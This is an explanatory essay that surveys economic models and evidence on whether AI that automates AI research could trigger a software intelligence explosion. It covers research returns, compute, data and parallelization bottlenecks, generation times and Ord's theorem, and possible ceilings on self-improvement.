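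But the table contains less evidence than its length suggests. Three of the rows concern computer vision, and most of the estimates use counts of papers or their authors to measure research. If that is a poor measure, most of the estimates are wrong for the same reason. Only the chess estimate comes from a detailed record over time, and it is also the only one below 1. This is a reason to distrust the high values that come from simple division, though not a conclusive one, because chess programs are not much like language models.

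Most of the ranges include 1. The ranges for language models and SAT solvers lie entirely above it, but the SAT figure has a very weak basis. Erdil and colleagues derived it from a study that found software had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in SAT solving. Since hardware doubled in efficiency about every two years, they assumed that the software had too.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the evidence from Erdil and colleagues as inconclusive, but considers explosive growth plausible enough to prepare for. That is fair, since the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, uses an r of 1.25, with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, and treats β as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

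### Why the data are weak

Deciding whose research to count is hard. Language models rely on "residual connections", a way of passing information past some of a network's layers, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting only papers about language would miss that work, but counting all of computer vision would include many papers that never helped language models. The choice matters because a young, narrow field can grow much faster than the wider field, and faster growth in research effort gives a lower estimate of r.

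Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried measuring the research inputs of one company, OpenAI. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025 its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight as a research input, based on its share of research spending. If staff get the remaining third, r comes to about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from counting papers. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies, which this estimate leaves out. Research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities, so including them would raise r.

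The figures for progress are no better. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume software improved at a constant pace. They suspect progress may have sped up when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and that this quantity accounts for 45% of his uncertainty about whether an explosion would occur.

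Even with perfect records, it would be hard to tell how much progress research effort caused, because progress may also attract researchers by making a field look promising. When effort and progress both rise smoothly, statistical methods can't separate λ from β. In the data on American productivity, the two series match so closely that 67 years of figures provide only about three years' worth of information for this purpose. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

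Rapid growth in compute throughout the period further complicates the estimates for AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that some software improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may therefore have depended on bigger computers, and r would be lower if the stock of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates cover only pretraining, and including gains from later stages of training and from scaffolding would raise r.

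The existing estimates also mostly measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the equation L = C × A. The number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how much compute a model needs for inference, but most of the data describe how much compute it takes to train a model. Nobody knows whether research improves both kinds of efficiency at the same rate of return. If better training makes models more capable instead of reducing the compute needed to run them, the estimate also needs an assumption about how much a more capable researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, and call this "potentially questionable".

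### Can the equation stretch that far?

Economists developed the Jones equation for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion could multiply research labour many times within a few years, and nobody has tested the equation under such conditions.

The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, which is likely a problem. If λ is above zero, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time. Ho and Whitfill object that not even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could make infinite progress in five minutes. The copies would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation also has no term for generation time, the time one round of the loop takes. These omissions make the model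 too optimistic about very fast growth, though they matter less for a modest acceleration.

Another problem is that the equation treats AI labour as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research, since it would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Radford. His own model therefore requires AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to become more efficient at them.

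Ord points out that the standard model describes a "labour explosion", in which AI workers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use the research to make AI more intelligent whenever that helped more. But it is a lower bound only if the rest of the model holds. For instance, if researchers overestimated r because they underestimated the role of compute, the option of building more intelligent models might not make up for the error.

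### The experiments that could help

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have got most of what they can from existing records, and ask for experiments instead:

- Researchers could train models with different combinations of algorithms and data to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, though AI might also learn to produce better data.
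- A company could randomly give its researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. This would show how much software research depends on compute, without the usual difficulty that compute and staff grow together.
- Researchers could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, cheap experiments can go a long way.

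The last of these is expensive because testing an algorithm at the largest scale requires one of the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Random budgets would also make a company's research somewhat less efficient, since managers would normally give more compute to the projects they thought most promising. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the question, because researchers would still have to interpret the results with a model that might be wrong.

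### How soon could progress be ten times faster?

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, have calculated how quickly progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated AI research. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

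The rest follows from the equation for the growth rate. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the last. A tenfold increase in the growth rate therefore takes about 8.5 doublings, which make the software roughly 370 times as efficient. Chan and colleagues start from the current pace, at which better software halves the compute needed for training about every 4.5 months. They round up to nine doublings and add up the shrinking intervals:

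4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today, so what is now a year's progress would take about five weeks. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's speed and leaves out any immediate speedup from replacing thousands of human researchers with a much larger AI workforce.

It is quite fragile in other respects. It requires r to stay at 1.39 through all the doublings, although Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as software approaches physical limits. The estimates behind the average are also very uncertain. For reinforcement learning, the 90% range runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with either a rapid explosion or a marked slowdown.

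The timetable also depends on λ and β separately, and a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. Doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another more than they got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, and hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than the exponents themselves. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. With the values from *GATE*, it would take more than six years, and software would first have to become about three trillion times as efficient. So r can be well above 1 without causing anything people would recognise as an explosion.

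Chan and colleagues also leave out shortages of compute and data to keep the calculation simple. Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. Suppose that research depends on labour and on compute for experiments, that compute has two-thirds of the weight, and that more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. If AI multiplies the labour while the stock of chips stays the same, only labour's one-third weight contributes to the feedback loop, so r is divided by three. The estimate then falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision, and progress would slow down after full automation.

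## Could scarce computing power, data or human work stop the acceleration?

Ho and Whitfill divided r by three because they assumed that extra researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output no matter how much the other grows. Ho and Whitfill set σ to exactly 1 in their calculation.

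If experiment compute, K, and research labour, L, have equal weight, the usual formula for research output, F, is:

F = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, it becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows output if AI multiplies the labour while the compute for experiments stays the same, with today's output set to 1.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
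| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour only doubles output, and further labour adds almost nothing. At σ = 2, the same increase multiplies output by 30, and further labour keeps raising it. The row for 0.83 matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers makes software progress only about 30 times as fast.

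A σ slightly below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but that ceiling would still leave room for a temporary burst of progress. Suppose λ is 0.6, so that duplicated work reduces the 32-fold rise in output to an eightfold rise in speed, and β is 0.4, so that each doubling of software efficiency slows progress by about a quarter. Progress then returns to its starting pace after seven and a half doublings, when software is about 180 times as efficient. If the starting pace is one doubling every 4.5 months, those doublings take about 14 months, compared with almost three years without the burst.

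### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They use the Jones equation, but research output depends on experiment compute as well as labour. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on σ:

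- If σ is above 1, the condition is λ > β, as before, because labour can make up for the fixed stock of chips.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight must exceed β. With a weight of one-third, r has to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since a fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

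Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute is a good substitute for staff, companies should respond by using a lot more of it per employee. They measured σ as the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58. If that estimate is right, a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

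But a given amount of compute may produce less useful research than it once did. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, each test needs more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

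The result flips because raw compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment of nearly that size costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute throughout the period. When buyers spend a larger share on something as its price falls, they are using it in place of other things, so raw compute looks like a substitute for staff. If the price is rising instead, a larger share means they can't easily do without it, so near-frontier experiments look like a complement.

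Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The news outlet The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu's assumption means that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on changes in headcount. The ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

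The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, it fell to 0.89, below the threshold. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across all their checks, but these two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

If researchers do need near-frontier experiments, better algorithms won't remove the shortage of computing power, because they make experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion. An experiment near the frontier would still take up as large a share of the chips. Learning from smaller tests would help more. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips.

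Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a key question is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could plausibly improve these methods. If AI kept getting better at designing small tests, the number of useful experiments could grow without more chips.

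The historical evidence is less encouraging. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a gain in training efficiency of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6-fold from other changes. A researcher who tested the scale-dependent changes only on small models might have missed much of their value.

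Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such changes as a compute bottleneck that some earlier analyses of a software intelligence explosion ignored. This bottleneck makes an explosion look less likely, but the article also argues that some of those analyses underestimated how fast software has been improving, which makes an explosion look more likely.

Cunningham and colleagues show how scale dependence could stop progress altogether, using a deliberately extreme formula:

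capabilities = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, capabilities rise as A climbs from 50 to 100, but further improvement in A has no effect until T rises too. However, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found so many scale-dependent improvements because companies kept scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements that work without extra scale, although nobody knows how many exist.

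### Tasks that only people can do

Whitfill and Wu's conditions apply once AI can replace a human researcher completely. Tadepalli studies the period before that, when people still do part of the work. He separates AI progress into *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, how much output it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If a model gets better at a task it could already do, that counts as efficiency.

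In his model, σ measures how easily one research task can make up for another, not how easily labour can replace chips. He sets it to 0.61, the value used in *GATE*, so a task that only people can do limits total research output. The table applies his formula to a company whose human staff would produce one unit of research without AI, and measures AI labour in multiples of that staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output if AI labour is 10 times the staff | Output if AI labour is 1,000 times the staff |
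| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, efficiency gains that provide a hundred times more AI labour hardly raise output, because people still have to do the other half. Making AI more capable doesn't help either if there is too little AI labour. When AI labour is only ten times that of the staff, it makes no difference whether AI can do 90% or 99% of the tasks, because automating more of them only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Output can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, which is 11 times that of the staff alone. It gets close to a thousand times only when AI labour is plentiful and AI can do nearly all the tasks.

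To turn this into conditions for an explosion, Tadepalli supposes that a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% (eta) and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ% (mu). With the number of people and chips fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the r estimated earlier, applied to the compute needed to run an AI model. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles. The lower of the two eventually determines the pace, so high returns in one can't make up for low returns in the other. AI never takes over every task in this model, but an explosion requires only that the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

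Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. From the lengths of METR's 96 tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. His estimate is:

capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

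The 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of time horizons on a logarithmic scale, or a doubling every 131 days. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to compute. The 1.31 measures how quickly long tasks become rarer, and 0.86 is the growth rate of research staff on the same logarithmic scale. Without rounding, the result is 3.45. Efficiency returns are only 1.07, because efficiency grew at 0.92 a year, barely faster than staff.

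Both figures are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range that covers the published evidence:

| Result | Share of simulations |
| --- | --- |
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and he thinks the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model is right. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. If so, how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run matters more than how quickly it learns new tasks.

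That finding depends heavily on using a task's length to measure its difficulty. Choosing which experiment to run might take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be beyond an AI that can complete day-long software tasks. METR's tasks also aren't representative of AI researchers' work. If the work that resists automation consists of short but difficult judgements, longer time horizons won't enable AI to do it, and the figure of 3.45 for capability returns is too high.

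The model also counts only the compute used to run AI researchers, leaving out the other two main uses, training and experiments. It therefore can't show whether a shortage of compute for either would prevent an explosion. If plentiful experiments were a further requirement, fewer than 49% of the simulations would meet every condition. The model could also underestimate the acceleration, because it doesn't cover full automation and treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as a more efficient version of one that chooses adequately.

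Uneven progress in software could also limit the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. If two processes each use half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls to 50.5% of what it was. Overall efficiency roughly doubles, but further work on the same process adds almost nothing. They call this a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

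Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. They expect smaller gains in designing new kinds of network, where a proper test takes many resources.

### Data and feedback

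AI models need training data as well as computing power. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, new internet data will arrive too slowly to keep AI improving even at today's pace. People can write demonstrations for models to imitate, but they may struggle to write useful ones for systems that surpass them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly overcome this limit by training models on their own attempts, which a program can check quickly and with little computing power. If each check takes one minute, one machine can check about 10,000 attempts in a week, and many machines can check far more.

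Biology experiments often provide much less feedback. If an experiment takes a week, a laboratory bench produces one result a week. That result may also be noisy, since a treatment can help one patient and not another for unrelated reasons. Halving the random error in an average takes four times as many independent trials. Running experiments in parallel helps, but each one costs money, and extra laboratories do not make cells grow faster. A more intelligent system could choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it would still have to wait for some of the results.

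AI research has some of the same advantages as programming. An agent can change a training method, try it on a small model, and measure whether the model learns faster. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to leave other abilities behind than to stop AI from improving at this kind of work. This is a reason to expect the uneven progress that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The gap might not last. They suggest that an AI with narrow skills could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in the slower fields too.

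Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Epoch AI thinks better data might explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, the self-improvement loop would need a continuing supply of better data as well as clever code and a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress has let models get more out of the same data and that data therefore won't become a bottleneck.

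The distinction matters less if AI can produce the data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering internet text probably gave a one-time gain. But developers are only starting to learn how to build good practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI could help design them. Such tasks are easiest to design when a program can check the answers, so AI's help would most benefit the fields that are already ahead.

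### When better AI also brings more chips

All these limits are strictest when the stock of chips is fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so better software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up work on software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which more capable AI raises output and some of the extra income pays for further research.

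Feedback loops in software and hardware can accelerate growth together even if neither would do so alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software progress by 0.7% and the speed of hardware progress by 0.4%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware raises the speed of hardware progress by 0.7% and of software progress by 0.4%. For growth to accelerate, speed has to rise by more than 1% for each 1% improvement. Software and hardware each reach only 0.7% alone. But if both improve by 1%, the speed of progress in each rises by 0.7% from its own improvement and 0.4% from the other's, or 1.1% in total, so growth accelerates.

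Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth in the equations, within six years. They also find that tasks that remain hard to automate do not prevent this if automation of the others advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues caution that there is little evidence on whether it will.

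In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic case, more chips would not necessarily solve the shortage of experiments. If a company used its new chips to make its largest training run ten times bigger, and each useful experiment also had to be ten times bigger, it could run no more experiments than before. The extra chips would help only if the company kept some of them for additional experiments instead of using them all to make its runs bigger.

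The hardware loop is also slower than the software loop, and it needs money and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies pay for much of their expansion with outside investment, not revenue, and that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Investors, power companies and local governments can all slow acceleration if it requires a growing supply of chips, but a loop that needs only better software could run in one company's existing data centres.

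## How fast and how far could self-improvement go before it stops?

Even a self-improvement loop that needs only better software takes time to complete each cycle. A person or an AI has to think of an improvement, test it, build it into a new system and deploy it. The Jones equation has no term for this delay, and its solutions can reach infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that real loops are very unlikely to do the same, mainly because of this delay.

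### Why a fixed delay rules out infinity

Suppose an AI's ability, A, grows at a rate equal to its own square:

dA/dt = A²

If A starts at 1 and time runs in years, A reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and infinity after a year. This can happen because the equation is continuous, so every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next, and infinitely many improvements fit into the year.

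Now suppose that improvements arrive as finished systems, one a year, and that each new system's ability, A, is the previous system's ability plus the square of that ability. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite after every round, and only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. A rule with faster growth would give bigger numbers, but they would still be finite.

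The only way for such a loop to reach infinity is to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on the gains in ability they bring. A reaches infinity at a finite time if and only if both of these hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

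ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Infinitely many rounds of self-improvement must all finish by some date, and their gains must add up to more than any finite number.

Rounds that last 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on meet the first condition because they add up to two years. Shrinking towards zero isn't enough, since rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also do that, but their total grows without limit. The condition on gains is easy to meet. The gains don't have to grow, so a loop that added one point every round would meet it. But if the rounds shrink too slowly, no gain is large enough to make up for it.

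Whether a process reaches infinity is a poor guide to how dramatic it would be, as two of Ord's examples show when we work out how long they take. In one, the rounds last 1 year, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. A never becomes infinite, but if it starts at 1, it passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in just over two years. In the other, the nth round adds 1/n to A and lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is just short enough to keep the total time finite. A does reach infinity, but this takes about a century, and after 50 years A has risen by only 69. No real AI would follow either rule. Still, an explosion in the ordinary sense doesn't require infinity, and Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

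The theorem matters more for interpreting the evidence. Suppose an index of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the standard economic models, a growth rate that rises with ability means that ability will become infinite in a finite time. In a loop with separate rounds, it may not. If this pattern continued, ability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every t. Shrinking doubling times don't prove that growth will become infinite either, because if each round brings more doublings than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord concludes that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of data whether growth would become infinite. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

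### What a floor does to Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, observed in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so if artificial computer scientists became as numerous as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. As computing got cheaper, the same budget would then buy more artificial computer scientists.

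Suppose someone spent $10 million a year on such machines at a time when $100 million would buy the equivalent of the whole human field. Solomonoff's equations would then reach infinity in about 11 years, or in less than five with ten times the budget. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought the artificial community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

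Ord uses the numbers from Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the example, in which successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. The doublings take four years in total and the gains have no limit, so the example meets both conditions of the theorem.

If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 46½ months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. The table also shows two longer minimum times.

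| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years | Growth per year after that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum | Infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64 times | About 260,000 times | 4,096-fold |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 16-fold |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 2-fold |

Every floor turns the runaway curve into an ordinary exponential, but its growth rate depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of a month, growth would still be so fast that it would hardly matter that the curve no longer heads for infinity. With a floor of a year, progress never gets more than twice as fast as it was at the start. Every row also assumes that each doubling is no harder than the one before, but in chip research doublings have become harder.

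### What sets the length of a round

Some of the loops that Ord lists are far faster than others. An agent can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own instructions still has the same weights. Ord therefore expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

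The most obvious limit on the speed of a software loop is the time it takes to train a model. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

That trend works against an explosion, but it partly reflects developers' choices. A developer who starts a run later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run is wasteful. Epoch AI estimates that, at recent rates of progress, runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and it expects the trend to reach this limit around 2027. Faster progress would lower the limit. By the same reasoning, if a year's worth of algorithmic progress took only five weeks, the longest worthwhile run would last about a month.

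Developers can also use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. For the whole loop to go twice as fast, the training run also has to take half as long. A sixth doubling makes this possible, because the developer can then train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time. Acceleration takes about 20% longer as a result, but it doesn't stop. In a more extreme case, where one doubling is enough to double the pace of research, the loop needs two, so acceleration takes about twice as long.

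This works best if developers shorten their runs gradually, as research speeds up. If full automation came suddenly, their runs would still be long. The table shows how many months pass between full automation and infinite capabilities in a simple spreadsheet model of the sudden case. In the model, software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
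| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The bottom row also starts from a faster pace than the others. With a first run of 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. The model can still reach infinity because it represents retraining as a continuous process, which lets the delay shrink to zero. Under Ord's theorem, any fixed minimum delay, however short, would prevent the model from reaching infinity. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing the cases than for predicting dates.

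Developers can improve an existing model without building a new one, by making it cheaper to run, giving it better tools, or repeatedly post-training it. Chan and colleagues mention repeated post-training as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but consider it unclear how far this can go.

A round also includes the work before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe how companies run experiments at various sizes, generate data, and train models that they never release. Adding researchers can't shorten all of this work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better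 methods make a single experiment finish sooner.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the growth model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. If it improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump, because copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people. After that, the limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once would apply again at a higher level. Hardly anyone has studied how fast that limit rises.

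Rounds of chip improvement take the longest, because manufacturing and construction take years. They may get longer as companies grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. At recent growth rates, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Faster chip design would do little to shorten the time it takes to build factories and data centres.

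### Where progress could level off

Ability may have a ceiling as well. Ord lists several kinds, and self-improvement would stop at whichever came first, at least for a while:

- The starting system. Some limitation of the first AI could stall the process early.
- Training data. Above human level, AI has to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this would slow an explosion without stopping it.
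- Algorithms. Even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what some other kind of program could do with the same compute.
- Hardware. The best possible silicon chip might likewise be far below what physics allows.
- Physical resources. The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- Intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

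Nobody knows how high most of these ceilings are. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, relies on interviewees' guesses about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. In a later discussion, one of the two agreed that their simulations should have used a much wider range, which would make very large explosions more likely. Sandberg (2018) finds that computers are far from the physical limits on processing speed, but that communication and sensing already operate at theirs. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would still wait just as long for a signal from the other side of the world.

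Ord thinks it quite plausible that the generation time will reach its floor before ability reaches its ceiling. If each round also improves AI by a constant percentage, there are four phases, which he numbers from zero:

0. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI does more and more of the work, the rounds get shorter, and the growth rate climbs.
2. The rounds can't get any shorter. Research is now fully automatic, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
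3. Ability approaches its ceiling, and growth fades until the curve is flat.

Suppose, for example, that each round makes AI 50% better and that the rounds shrink from a year to a month. Growth then climbs from 50% a year to about 130-fold a year. If the ceiling is a million times the level at which phase 2 begins, AI improving at the faster rate would reach it in less than three years. Raising the ceiling another millionfold would add only about three more years. Phase 2 could therefore be short even if there were a lot left to discover. If AI reached its ceiling while the rounds were still getting shorter, phase 2 wouldn't happen.

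### Would it end in superintelligence?

The four phases don't determine how intelligent the final system would be, because A can stand for different things. In most growth models, it stands for efficiency, and greater efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers without making any of them smarter. At least in fields where the work can be divided, a vast number of them together might meet Google DeepMind's stricter definition of superintelligence, which compares a system with tens of thousands of experts. But if they all lacked some ability, such as judging which questions are worth asking, running more of them might not supply it.

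Even unlimited efficiency might not produce AI that excels at every kind of task. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ord thinks it is unclear whether today's kinds of network and training could produce a system that excels at tasks whose output can't be scored cleanly, even with infinite compute. Chan and colleagues see a related gap in models of self-improvement, because nobody knows how a single measure of software quality should weigh a cheaper system against a more capable one.

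Some measures of ability can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 10,000, then one in a million. If it stops making mistakes, the time between failures becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right has only gone from 99% to 100%. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer work METR tests, but it might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

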